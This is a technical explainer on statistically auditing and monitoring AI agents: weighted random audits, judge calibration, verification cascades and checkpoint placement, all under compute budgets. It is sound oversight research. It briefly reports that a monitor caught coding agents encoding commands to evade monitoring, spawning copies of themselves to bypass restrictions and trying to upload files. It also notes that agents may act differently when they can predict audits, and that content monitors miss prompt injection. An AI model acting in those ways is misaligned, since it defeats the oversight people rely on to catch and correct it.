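When some records are more likely to be sampled than others, the raw results are misleading. With the Neyman quotas above, about 6.9% of the sampled trajectories would be bad, although the true rate is 2.9%. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each result by the probability that its record was audited.

Let aᵢ be the audit probability of record i, yᵢ the loss that a thorough check would find there, and Rᵢ a variable that is 1 if the company audits the record and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated total loss is

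Σ Rᵢyᵢ/aᵢ.

On average Rᵢ equals aᵢ, so record i contributes aᵢ × yᵢ/aᵢ = yᵢ on average, and the estimate averages out to the true total. Here is an example with four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Audit probability | True loss | Contribution if audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $0 | $0 |
| B | 0.5 | $400 | $800 |
| C | 0.2 | $100 | $500 |
| D | 0.2 | $0 | $0 |

The true total is $500. If the company decides on each trajectory independently, it audits both B and C 10% of the time and estimates $1,300. It audits B but not C 40% of the time ($800), C but not B 10% of the time ($500), and neither 40% of the time ($0). The average estimate is $130 + $320 + $50 = $500. A single estimate can be far off, since the standard deviation is $447. Auditing more records makes the relative error smaller.

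Every record needs an audit probability above zero, because no weight can correct for a record that can never be sampled. If the company never audits 500 of its 5,000 trajectories, even perfect knowledge of the other 4,500 leaves the total number of bad ones uncertain by 500.

Very small audit probabilities are also a problem. A bad trajectory with an audit probability of 0.001 is rarely sampled, but when it is, it adds 1,000 bad trajectories to the estimate. Overseers therefore usually set a minimum audit probability for every record.

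The company also has to know each trajectory's probability of being audited. Suppose it selects long trajectories with probability 0.2, but half of those checks run out of time and it drops them. The real audit probability is 0.1, so an estimate weighted using 0.2 counts only half of the bad long trajectories. The company should finish those checks or report how many are missing. It should also select trajectories with a random number generator after the run has ended, partly because an agent that can predict an audit may behave differently.

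### Counting trajectories instead of actions

Checking 100 trajectories means checking 2,000 actions, but these are not 2,000 independent results. An agent that misreads an invoice at step 3 may get the next ten steps wrong for the same reason. If each trajectory has k actions and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance is

1 + (k − 1)ρ

times what it would be for the same number of independent actions. With k = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 10.5, so the 2,000 actions are worth about 190 independent ones. If none of them is bad, treating them as independent would bound the rate of bad actions at 0.15%. But if bad trajectories are bad from start to finish, the right bound is 3%.

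Whole tasks can also be related. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated eight equally good systems working on ten tasks from each of 40 software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false claim of a difference between the systems in 18.8% of simulations. Grouping the tasks by repository reduced this to 3.5%.

The company could instead draw 2,000 single actions at random from the whole day. This gives a much more precise estimate of the share of bad actions, but checking an action often requires reading the steps before it, which takes more compute. Checks on isolated actions can also miss harm that builds up over a run.

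### Combining a judge with a random audit

A low-compute judge can screen every record, but the share it flags differs from the share that is bad. Suppose the company's screen flags all 145 bad trajectories and 10% of the good ones, about 630 in total, or 12.6%. In a random audit of 50 trajectories, the screen flags six and the thorough check confirms one. The screen overstated the rate in this sample by 5/50, or 10 percentage points. Subtracting that from 12.6% gives a corrected estimate of 2.6%.

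This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that it is unbiased however often the judge is wrong, provided that the audited records come from the same population as the rest. When the judge reads every record, the variance with m audits is about

(d − b²)/m,

where d is the rate at which the judge and the thorough check disagree and b is the judge's average error. In this example both are 0.097, so the numerator is 0.088. Ignoring the screen and using only the audit results would give p(1 − p) = 0.028. Subtracting the screen's errors in this way is therefore three times worse than not using the screen at all.

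Turning each flag into a probability first fixes this. About 23% of flagged trajectories are bad and none of the others are, so the company should predict 0.23 for a flagged trajectory and 0 for the rest. This reduces the numerator to 0.022, 21% lower than with the audit alone.

The augmented estimator that Ameur and colleagues recommend combines such predictions with inverse-probability weights:

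p̂ = (1/N) Σ [mᵢ + (Rᵢ/aᵢ)(yᵢ − mᵢ)].

Here yᵢ is 1 if a thorough check would find record i bad and 0 otherwise, and mᵢ is the predicted probability that yᵢ = 1, based on the judge's verdict and features such as the length of the trajectory. The estimate starts with mᵢ for every record. For each record the company audits, it then adds (yᵢ − mᵢ)/aᵢ.

The estimator stays unbiased when the judge is wrong because each correction is divided by the probability of an audit, so rarer corrections are proportionally larger. Suppose a bad trajectory, whose correct value is 1, has a prediction of 0.1 and an audit probability of 0.2. It counts as 0.1 the four times in five that it isn't audited, and as 0.1 + 0.9/0.2 = 4.6 when it is. The average is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 4.6 = 1. Any other prediction would give the same average, but a more accurate one makes the corrections smaller and the estimate more precise.

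This requires the company to draw the audits independently with known probabilities, and to make the prediction for each record without using that record's audit result. Ameur and colleagues meet the second condition by splitting the records into groups and fitting the predictions for each group on the other groups. The estimate will still be too low if the thorough check misses bad trajectories. For example, if the check finds 90% of them and the true rate is 2.9%, the estimate will centre on 2.6%.

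The judge also has to improve the estimate more than spending the same compute on audits would. Screening every action uses half the company's daily budget, which leaves enough for 50 audits instead of 100. With the screen above, the standard error would be 2.1 points, compared with 1.66 for 100 audits and no screen. The screen would need a false alarm rate below about 2.8% to give a lower standard error than the 100 audits. If the company already screens every action to catch bad ones, using the results to improve the estimate takes no extra screening compute.

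The gains from different ways of using a judge also overlap somewhat. After Liu and colleagues sorted items into ten bins by score, even the best linear correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. A team that has already stratified by score may not need the more complicated estimator.

Choosing audit probabilities record by record brings modest gains. The best rule sets each probability in proportion to the standard deviation of the result given everything the judge reported, subject to the minimum. Ameur and colleagues simulated learning this rule from a first wave of audits. With 20,000 records, the learned rule did no better than uniform auditing, whose variance was 7.7% above the ideal. With 500,000, its variance was within 1.8% of the ideal. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026)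 reports another simulation, in which this approach saved 10.4% of human labels. Directing audits to items on which several judges disagreed was much worse than uniform auditing, perhaps because judges can disagree about cases that are clear to people.

### Judges that fail on long trajectories

Many evaluations skip the random audit. They measure a judge's error rates once on a labelled sample and use them to correct the results for every agent. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, here the share of successful runs that it accepts, and t the share of failed runs that it rejects. If the judge accepts a share j of an agent's runs, the corrected success rate is

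(j + t − 1)/(s + t − 1).

This works only if s and t are the same for the new agent's runs, but there is evidence that they can vary a lot. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) is a collection of web-agent trajectories that experts labelled for success, side effects and repeated actions. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of three judges on this data. The judges' sensitivity fell from 0.840 to 0.182, from 0.884 to 0.364, and from 0.876 to 0.477 between the shortest third of trajectories and the longest. Longer runs may differ in other ways, so length alone may not explain the drop.

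Such a drop can make the corrected success rate badly wrong. Suppose someone calibrates the first judge on short runs, with s = 0.84 and t = 0.9, then applies it to an agent that succeeds half the time but produces only long runs. The judge accepts 0.5 × 0.182 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 14.1% of these runs. The corrected success rate is then 0.041/0.74 = 5.5%, although the true rate is 50%.

Using more judge compute can increase the chance of rejecting a successful long run. If a single judge call accepts such a run with probability 0.182, a majority vote of three independent calls accepts it with probability 0.087.

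Ameur and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated benchmark of four agents. They gave the single correction the exact average error rates, which ruled out a small calibration sample as the cause of its errors. The correction still never recovered the true ranking in 250 replications, and its 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time. The augmented estimator with a uniform random audit had a mean error of 0.023, compared with 0.168 for the single correction, and its intervals contained the true rate 93.9% of the time.

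Estimating a separate error rate for each type of trajectory helps, but it requires many labels. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues divided trajectories into 48 types by length, task and use of tools. With 600 calibration labels, only 21% of the new runs belonged to types with enough labels, and the mean error was 0.188. With 4,800 labels, the share rose to 80% and the error fell to 0.077. A random audit of 12% of the new runs kept the error between 0.018 and 0.020. Ameur and colleagues don't report the number of new runs, so it's unclear which approach used fewer labels.

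These simulations assume that judge errors vary in a particular way. Real data on newer judges confirm that the errors are large and differ between models. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 931 trajectories of agents operating phones. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, and the errors moved agents by up to 13 places in the rankings. In the cases that nearly all judging methods got wrong, GPT-5-mini mostly rejected successful runs (30 of 48), while Qwen2.5-VL-72B mostly accepted failed ones (71 of 78). Pairs of human annotators agreed only 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences, so human labels aren't perfect either.

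If an audit is impossible, the success rate may have to be reported as a range. In a worked example, Ameur and colleagues had no usable calibration data for 20% of an agent's runs. Counting all of these as failures, then all as successes, gave bounds of 44.5% and 64.5% on the success rate. The true rate was 52.5%, while extrapolating from the short runs gave 43.1%, which is below the range.

### Watching an audit as results arrive

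An overseer who checks the results after each audit and stops when they seem clear will often be wrong, as with other repeated tests. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of 3,000 runs each and recalculated the confidence interval after every run. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate after every run in only 53.5% of streams. A confidence sequence did so in 99.5%, but its intervals were wider on average.

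The confidence sequence uses the betting method from run monitoring. For each candidate rate p, the overseer calculates

W = m + (R/a)(y − m) − p

for each new record. If p is the true rate, W averages zero, so multiplying her money by 1 + λW is a fair bet. She splits her starting dollar between bets that the rate is higher than p and bets that it is lower, and rules out p if her total reaches $20. The rates that remain form the 95% confidence sequence. The judge's predictions and the audit probabilities can change along the way, as long as she sets them using only earlier results.

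The size of each bet, λ, must be smaller than the minimum audit probability, or a single result could put the bettor in debt. A very low minimum therefore forces small bets, and evidence accumulates more slowly.

Gao and colleagues' method also produces a confidence sequence. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers, it needed about 870 labels to reach an interval 0.10 wide, while the best alternative needed about 1,100. In simulations, its intervals remained valid when all the judges had the same bias, when their errors were highly correlated, and when they all failed on the same 8% of items.

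The guarantee for a stream assumes one unchanged agent working on independently drawn tasks. For a fixed set of records, the overseer can use a version designed for sampling without replacement. *RiLACS* (2021) applies it to elections, where officials draw ballots at random and confirm the result as soon as the whole interval supports it. To check the claim that fewer than 3% of yesterday's trajectories were bad, the company could likewise draw trajectories at random until the whole interval is below 3%. If the budget runs out first, it would report the interval it has.

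### New test runs where the logs are thin

Random audits can only measure what is in the records. A new version of an agent may get into situations that the old version rarely or never reached, and reweighting the old logs cannot make up for the missing data. The overseer then needs new test runs, which Li, Bi and Ding (2026) call probes in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*.

Their method chooses probes so that the logs and probes together resemble the new agent's behaviour. Let d be the share of time that the new agent spends in a given situation taking a given action, and q the share of the combined data on that pair. The method minimises

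Σ d²/q,

which equals 1 for a perfect match and grows without limit if the data lack something the agent does often.

Suppose the new agent spends half its time in each of two situations, but 98% of the logged data come from the first. The sum is 0.25/0.98 + 0.25/0.02 = 12.8. If a fifth of the combined data come from probes that simply run the new agent, the sum falls to 2.4. If those probes all go to the second situation instead, it falls to 1.5.

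Probes can reach a chosen situation only by passing through others, so the method estimates from the data how each action leads from one situation to the next, and considers only patterns of visits that some policy could produce. It runs a batch of probes, updates its estimates and plans the next batch, usually three times. The final estimate weights all the data by d/q, much like inverse-probability weighting.

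Li and colleagues tested this in Gridworld (a small maze), in LunarLander (a simulated spacecraft landing) and on driving scenes from Waymo. For the driving scenes, the logs came from human drivers and the probes ran in a simulator. The table gives the mean squared error for Gridworld and LunarLander, and the root mean squared error, times 100, for driving. Errors can be compared only within a row.

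| Test | Logged runs | Probes | Logs only | Probes that run the new agent | Adaptive probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 100 | 5 | 8.81 | 0.744 | 0.085 |
| Gridworld | 200 | 100 | 8.02 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 | 200 | 120.7 | 55.5 | 23.8 |
| Waymo driving | 1,000 | 50 | 3.82 | 2.34 | 1.13 |
| Waymo driving | 500 | 100 | 4.03 | 1.55 | 1.72 |

The gain was largest when probes were scarce. With more probes or fewer logs, simply running the new agent sometimes did as well or slightly better. The LunarLander estimate was still poor, typically off by about 5 when the true value was about 14.

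None of these tests used a language-model agent. The method requires the probability of each action the new agent might take and works with a manageable number of situations, such as the 40 groups of driving states in the Waymo test. For a language-model agent, someone would first have to group whole conversations in a way that preserves what matters for safety. The method also estimates average performance, and Li and colleagues leave rare worst outcomes to future work.

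## Dividing a fixed budget among checks

The invoicing company can use one unit of its compute budget to check one action thoroughly or to screen a hundred. It has only 2,000 units a day, so it needs a way to compare checks that differ in the compute they use, their accuracy and the losses they could prevent.

### Ranking checks by loss prevented per unit

Suppose action i is bad with probability pᵢ and would then cost Lᵢ. A check that catches a share s of bad actions in time to stop them prevents an expected loss of

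vᵢ = pᵢ s Lᵢ.

If check i uses cᵢ units, the company should rank all possible checks by vᵢ/cᵢ and work down the list until the budget runs out. A plan that includes a check worth $3 per unit but leaves out one worth $10 per unit can't be the best, because moving one unit from the first check to the second would prevent another $7 in losses.

The ratio at the cut-off is the value of one more unit of compute. If the next check on the list would prevent $7 of loss per unit, extra compute is worth buying at any price below $7 per unit.

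The ranking gives the best allocation if checks can be split into small pieces. With whole checks, it can leave some of the budget unused. Given 10 units, following the ranking would mean running a 6-unit check that prevents $7 in losses instead of two 5-unit checks that prevent $5 each, although the pair would prevent $10. The shortfall is always less than the value of the first check that doesn't fit, so the shortfall hardly matters when there are thousands of small checks.

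### Four plans for the same 2,000 units

Suppose 100 of the company's 100,000 daily actions are bad, and irreversible actions are bad at the same rate as ordinary ones. On average, one of the bad actions is then irreversible and the other 99 are ordinary, so the company loses $69,800 a day if nobody checks anything.

Thoroughly checking 2,000 random actions would cover two bad ones and catch 1.8, on average. The company could instead use 1,000 units to screen every action, then thoroughly check the 1,000 with the highest scores. If the screen puts 80 of the 100 bad actions in that group, the company catches 72. Even a very weak screen would help, because screening only halves the number of thorough checks and so breaks even if the top 1,000 contain two bad actions.

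| Plan | Bad actions caught | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Check 2,000 random actions | 1.8 | $1,256 |
| Check all 1,000 irreversible actions and 1,000 random ordinary ones | 1.8 | $45,180 |
| Screen everything, check the top 1,000 | 72 | $50,256 |
| Check all irreversible actions, screen 50,000 ordinary ones and check the top 500 | 37 | $52,200 |

The last plan prevents the most loss, although it catches only about half as many bad actions as the third. The return from screening ordinary actions helps explain why. Screening 100 of them uses one unit and flags about one action, which takes another unit to check. Together, the screen and the check catch 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072 bad actions, worth $14.40, or $7.20 per unit.

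For irreversible actions, the company could screen all 1,000 and check the ten or so that score highest, which would take 20 units and prevent $36,000 in losses. Checking all 1,000 thoroughly would take another 980 units and prevent another $9,000, or about $9.20 per unit. Screening ordinary actions prevents only $7.20 per unit, so the company checks all the irreversible actions first and then screens ordinary ones until the budget runs out. At that point, one more unit would prevent another $7.20 in losses.

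### Catching and measuring compete for the same budget

The company can't learn from any of these plans how many bad actions it misses. Under the third plan, nobody thoroughly checks the 99,000 actions outside the top 1,000. The company can only find out how many of those are bad by using some of its checks on them.

Suppose it holds back 200 of its 1,000 thorough checks for a random sample of the unflagged actions. If it finds none bad, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate of unflagged actions is about 1.5%, or 1.7% after allowing for the one bad action in ten that a thorough check misses. Even at 1.5%, there could be almost 1,500 bad actions a day, although the true number in this example is at most 36.

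Spending 200 checks on a random sample also reduces the number of bad actions caught. If bad actions are no more common near the bottom of the top 1,000 than elsewhere in it, the company catches at most 14 fewer a day. The random sample would catch a bad action only about once every three weeks.

The measurement improves with each day of sampling, provided the agent doesn't change. After 15 days without a bad action in the sample, the company would have 3,000 clean results and a bound of 0.1%. That bound still allows about 100 missed bad actions a day, more than the company catches.

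A compromise is to audit the more suspicious unflagged actions with higher probability and correct for this with inverse-probability weights. How much of the budget should go to measurement depends on which decisions the results could change. If the company would keep running the agent at any failure rate below 2%, a sample of 200 with no failures may be enough. If it would shut the agent down at 0.1%, 200 checks a day are too few for a quick answer.

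### When the ranking fails

The ranking assumes that each check has a fixed value, but a check is worth less if another one would catch the same problems. Suppose two judges each catch 80% of bad actions and their errors are independent. Out of 100 bad actions, the first catches 80 and the second catches 16 of the remaining 20. If they instead miss the same 20, the second judge catches none of the remaining ones.

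Monitors of the same kind can share severe blind spots. Pramod and colleagues tested two kinds of monitor on prompt injection, in which a tool's output contains a malicious instruction. Monitors that judge the agent's actions scored a harmful trajectory higher than a harmless one 99% of the time. Monitors that judge the content of the conversation did so only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A company with one content monitor would therefore gain little protection against prompt injection by adding another.

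Recalculating the value of every remaining check after each choice corrects for overlap. If all checks use the same amount of compute, and each check's added value never increases as the plan grows, this procedure achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved this in 1978.

The 63% guarantee no longer applies when some checks are worth more together than apart. For example, a screen prevents no loss unless someone acts on its flags, so it would rank last by itself. The company has to rank the screen and its follow-up checks as one item, as in the $7.20 calculation.

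The estimates of pᵢ can also be wrong, and the company discovers the mistake only when it overestimates the risk, because it then checks the action. An action whose risk it underestimates stays low on the list, so the error goes unnoticed.

### Cascades

A cascade first runs a verifier that uses little compute, then sends only the unclear cases to one that uses more. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best policy has two thresholds if the first verifier's scores are accurate probabilities. The overseer passes actions that are very likely good, blocks those that are very likely bad, and sends the rest to the second verifier.

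The thresholds follow from comparing three costs. Let p be the probability that an action is bad, L the loss from passing a bad action, D the loss from blocking a good one, and c the price of a thorough check that is always right. Passing the action costs pL on average, blocking it costs (1 − p)D, and checking it costs c. Checking is therefore best when

c/L < p < 1 − c/D.

At a price of $7.20, with L = $200 and D = $20, the company should check ordinary actions whose p is between 3.6% and 64%. For irreversible actions, where L is $50,000, the lower threshold falls to 0.014%. The upper threshold depends on how much harm a wrongly blocked payment does. *ScopeJudge* (2026), a paper on monitoring security-testing agents, likewise recommends two settings instead of one best score, because a missed violation does more harm than an unnecessary call to a human. One setting keeps costs low, and the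 other catches as many violations as possible without too many false alarms.

To be useful, a screen has to give accurate probabilities, and its scores have to be far enough from the thresholds to settle most cases. A screen that gave every action a 0.1% chance of being bad would be perfectly calibrated for the company, but it wouldn't help to choose between actions.

Real scores are rarely so well calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also developed an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds during use:

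1. Choose a target for the share of bad cases that pass and another for the share of good cases that the system rejects.
2. Thoroughly check every case between the thresholds.
3. Also check cases outside the thresholds, each with a small known probability.
4. After a thorough check finds a bad case, make the threshold for passing stricter if the case would have passed, and slightly looser if not. Adjust the threshold for rejecting in the same way after each good case.
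5. Divide each adjustment by the probability of the check, so that rare random checks count for more.

Without the random checks, the cheap verifier could be confidently wrong about most cases and the algorithm would never find out.

Kiyani and colleagues tested this on small Sudoku puzzles, where a language model proposed one digit at a time. With a thorough check on every digit, the model solved 44.2% of puzzles and needed 5.32 checks per puzzle. With the algorithm, it solved 43.1% and needed 2.87 checks, 46% fewer. With the low-compute verifier alone, it solved 33.6%. The reduction in checks was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the low-compute verifier's scores were less decisive. Checks fell from 2.8 to about 2 per problem, and accuracy fell from 63.5% to 60%.

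The algorithm's guarantee makes no assumption about the cases or the cheap verifier, but it needs a lot of data. With N bad cases and a minimum audit probability of q, the share of bad cases that pass can exceed its target by a margin that includes

√(2 ln(4/δ)/(Nq)).

For a margin of five percentage points with q = 10% and δ = 5%, N is about 35,000. The company has 100 bad actions a day, so reaching N would take almost a year. Randomly checking 10% of its 99,000 unflagged actions would also use about five times its daily budget.

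*StepShield* describes a cascade whose first stage is not calibrated. This stage checks each step against 847 text patterns, which cost nothing to run. If the resulting confidence is at least 0.80 or at most 0.40, the cascade accepts the first stage's verdict. Otherwise, it sends the step to a language-model judge. The patterns settled 74.2% of steps, which cut the cost of judging 1,000 steps from $0.30 to about $0.08.

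| Detector | Accuracy | Bad trajectories caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 54% | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Cascade | 66% | 75.9% | 44.4% |
| Judge only | 95% | 95.4% | 5.6% |

The cascade was much worse than the judge because the second stage can't correct mistakes in cases the first stage has already decided. The patterns match suspicious-looking text, which also appears in harmless code, so high confidence didn't mean high accuracy.

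The cost figures come from a set of 7,935 trajectories and the accuracy figures from a separate set of 216, so any comparison between them is rough. If both applied to 1,000 trajectories of 12.7 steps, of which 8.1% were bad, the cascade would raise about 357 more false alarms and miss 16 more bad trajectories. It would save $2.83 in judge calls, which is less than one cent per extra false alarm.

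A different choice of test cases could have hidden this problem. The cascade had a lower false alarm rate than the judge (25.8% against 36.4%) on another set, whose clean trajectories came from the templates used to develop the patterns. A company should therefore set a cascade's thresholds on fresh cases.

A cascade also becomes less attractive as good monitors get cheaper. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (2026) reports a fast monitor that matched the strongest reasoning monitor in its comparison at 229 times lower cost, which would make screening every action affordable.

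### Placing checkpoints among several agents

When several agents work together, one agent's mistake can spread to others that use its output. Checking an early output can stop the mistake from spreading, but checking a later one covers more of the work. *BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which outputs to check under a fixed limit on the number of checks.

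The method represents the work as a graph in which each output points to the outputs that depend on it. Each output u gets a weight

w(u) = (rounds since the last audit of its agent) × (1 + number of outputs that depend on u).

An output's exposure is the sum of its own weight and the weights of all earlier outputs that can reach it without passing through a checkpoint. The aim is to minimise J, the total exposure of all outputs. The algorithm repeats these steps before each round:

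1. Calculate how much a checkpoint at each remaining output would reduce J.
2. Place a checkpoint at the output with the largest reduction.
3. Recalculate the reductions, and repeat until the budget for the round runs out.

During the round, an auditor model reads everything between one checkpoint and the next. If it finds a problem, the system redoes only that part of the work.

Suppose four agents work in a chain, A → B → C → D, and each has gone one round without an audit. The weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the exposures are 4, 7, 9 and 10, and J is 30. A checkpoint at A removes A's weight of 4 from three later outputs, which reduces J by 12. A checkpoint at B removes 4 + 3 = 7 from two outputs, which reduces J by 14. A checkpoint at C reduces J by 9, and one at D doesn't reduce it because nothing comes after D. The method therefore checks B first.

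The formula gives D a zero because it counts influence on other agents and ignores the money at stake. This is a weakness because the last agent in the chain may be the one that sends the payment. Wang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by always checking the agent that produces the final result. For an agent that takes irreversible actions along the way, the company would have to add the potential loss to the weights.

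Choosing one checkpoint at a time can also give poor results when information travels along parallel paths. Suppose A sends its output to B and C, and D uses both of their outputs. With a checkpoint only at B, A's error can still reach D through C. Checkpoints at both B and C would stop it. The 63% guarantee doesn't apply in this case because the second checkpoint can be worth more than the first.

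In the experiments, Wang and colleagues instructed 20% of the agents to insert false claims or corrupted results. The tasks were coordination problems from the AgentsNet benchmark, 150 logic questions and an exercise in generating research ideas. The comparison included five other defences, including PeerGuard, in which agents inspect one another's work, and a debate among several agents. The table gives the scores, with thousands of tokens used in brackets.

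| Method | AgentsNet | Logic | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.82 (26.7) | 0.92 (5.4) | 0.90 (23.0) |
| Attack, no defence | 0.44 (39.5) | 0.39 (6.8) | 0.38 (29.1) |
| GuardAgent | 0.57 (42.8) | 0.52 (7.3) | 0.59 (30.8) |
| AuditAgent | 0.71 (48.4) | 0.81 (7.5) | 0.73 (32.4) |
| TrinityGuard | 0.76 (55.0) | 0.86 (8.3) | 0.81 (37.9) |
| BRA-Audit | 0.82 (54.5) | 0.86 (8.2) | 0.90 (38.5) |
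| PeerGuard | 0.84 (65.8) | 0.89 (10.1) | 0.91 (47.3) |
| Multi-agent debate | 0.87 (76.1) | 0.93 (13.8) | 0.93 (60.5) |

BRA-Audit used 17.2% to 40.6% fewer tokens than PeerGuard and debate, but scored slightly lower than both. These defences differ in more than where they place checks, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of placement. A better test compares the placement rule with random placement, using the same auditor and the same number of checks. The rule raised the score on the research task from 0.82 to 0.90. It raised accuracy on the logic questions from 82% to 86%, a difference of six questions out of 150 that could be partly luck. The rule and random placement used similar numbers of tokens.

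Wang and colleagues also varied the share of outputs checked and found that each additional point of accuracy took more tokens as the share rose. On the logic questions, raising the share from 20% to 40% added 10 percentage points of accuracy for 1,280 more tokens per question, or 128 tokens per point. Raising it from 40% to 60% added 1.3 points for 1,390 tokens, or more than 1,000 per point. The extra audits partly offset their own token use, because the system found errors earlier and had less work to redo.

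Checking more outputs also led to more false alarms. On logic questions without an attack, the false alarm rate was zero when the auditor checked 20% of outputs, 4.7% when it checked 40%, and 12% when it checked all of them.

Checkpoints, like judges, can provide overlapping information. *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a manufacturing model of how errors pass from one production stage to the next. It fits the model to records of agents working together, then chooses a small set of outputs to observe that would distinguish different sources of error. If a retrieval error always changes two outputs in the same way, observing both adds little.

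### Splitting compute between finding an answer and checking it

An agent's work often draws on the same compute budget as the checks. The agent can use that budget to explore more possible steps (search), generate additional complete answers (sampling), or check the answers it already has (verification). A fixed split is wasteful because tasks differ in difficulty. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) points out that any fixed policy must either use too much compute on easy tasks or search too little on hard ones.

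Patel (2026), in *Anytime Verified Agents*, describes a controller that makes this choice during the task. The user sets a budget, and can also set a target reliability. In outline, the controller works as follows:

1. Generate a few initial answers.
2. Estimate how likely the current answer is to be wrong, and calibrate that estimate against past cases.
3. Estimate how much reliability each further use of compute would add, and spend more where the expected gain justifies it.
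4. Check answers with a cascade that starts with simple rules and can stop early.
5. Stop when the estimated reliability reaches the target or the budget runs out.

The published code, llmsresearch's *Anytime Verified Agents (AVA)*, estimates uncertainty from the model's word probabilities, how much its answers agree with each other, and how the run has gone. It has separate limits for tokens, tool calls and verification calls.

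Suppose the current answer has an estimated 80% chance of being right and the target is 90%. Another sample would use 100 tokens and add 3 percentage points, a verification would use 200 tokens and add 10, and a deeper search would use 300 tokens and add 8. Verification adds the most per token, so the controller runs it first. If it adds the expected 10 points, the controller stops. This is the same ranking by value per unit of compute, except that the controller recalculates the values as results come in. A performance profile could supply the first estimates.

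Patel tested the controller with GPT-5 and GPT-4o on mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH), questions that require several facts (HotpotQA) and programming tasks (HumanEval). The baselines were search to a fixed depth, a majority vote among a fixed number of answers, and verification of every answer. The controller reached the same levels of reliability with less compute and had comparable accuracy.

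These benchmarks have known answers, and a wrong attempt does no harm. An agent that pays invoices can draft several payments, but it must finish sampling and checking and choose one before it sends any. The stopping rule also relies on an estimate of reliability. If the model makes the same mistake in every answer, the answers agree, so the estimate is too high and the controller stops too soon.

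An answer may have to meet several requirements that take different amounts of compute to check. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (2026) proposes an algorithm that aims to certify as many candidate answers as possible by learning which ones take little compute to certify and which of their requirements to check next. For the company, this could mean checking a supplier's bank details before starting a full review of the contract. But certifying the most payments may not prevent the most loss, because the easiest payments to certify may be the least risky.

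### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads 99.9% of the traffic, including the agents' reasoning and tool calls. People review the more serious cases within 30 minutes. At this level of coverage, human attention is probably the limiting resource.

The monitor has found agents that encoded commands to get around monitoring, called other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had not found any sabotage or scheming.

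The 99.9% figure is the share of traffic the monitor reads, not the share of bad behaviour it catches. Most of the remaining 0.1% comes from bespoke or local setups, so it is not a random sample, and results from the other 99.9% may not apply to it.

OpenAI also reported that the monitor flagged everything employees had independently reported, as well as other cases. If employees had reported a random sample of 50 bad trajectories and the monitor had flagged all 50, we could be 95% confident that its miss rate was below 5.8%. But employees report behaviour that they notice, which is probably also easier for the monitor to detect.

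Suppose a million trajectories include 1,000 bad ones, of which 200 are conspicuous and 800 are subtle. The monitor catches all the conspicuous ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or 280 in total. Employees report 50, all of them conspicuous. The monitor catches every trajectory that employees report but misses 72% of the bad ones.

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice, multiplying the two counts, and dividing by the number of animals caught both times. Here, the same method gives 280 × 50/50 = 280 bad trajectories instead of 1,000. The formula works only if being in one catch doesn't make an animal more likely to be in the other, but that isn't true of these checks.

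To measure the miss rate, OpenAI would need to thoroughly check a random sample of the trajectories its monitor didn't flag, using a verifier with different blind spots. In this example, 720 of the almost one million unflagged trajectories are bad, so the sample would need about 4,200 trajectories for a 95% chance of including at least one bad one.

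## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a sample

If a failure occurs once in ten million trajectories, a random sample needs about 30 million of them for a 95% chance of including it. When n checks find no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. To show that fewer than one action in a million is bad, the invoicing company would therefore need about 3 million thorough checks with no failures, which would take four years' budget. Even that rate would allow up to about one bad action every ten days, because the company's agents take a million actions in that time.

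### Replaying real conversations

A large developer can sample much more than the invoicing company can. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI forecasts a new model's behaviour from old conversations:

1. Pick a random user message from recent traffic and keep the conversation up to that point.
2. Discard the old model's reply and let the new model write one.
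3. Have another model grade the reply for each kind of misbehaviour.
4. Use the share of replies that show each kind as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary from June, describes a study of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. Across three releases, the forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5.

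The correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the actual rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. With a range that wide, forecasts that are all wrong by a factor of two or three can still correlate well with the actual rates.

A harder test is to compare the simulation with the assumption that rates will stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but on average it was no better (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but an overseer doesn't know beforehand which categories those will be.

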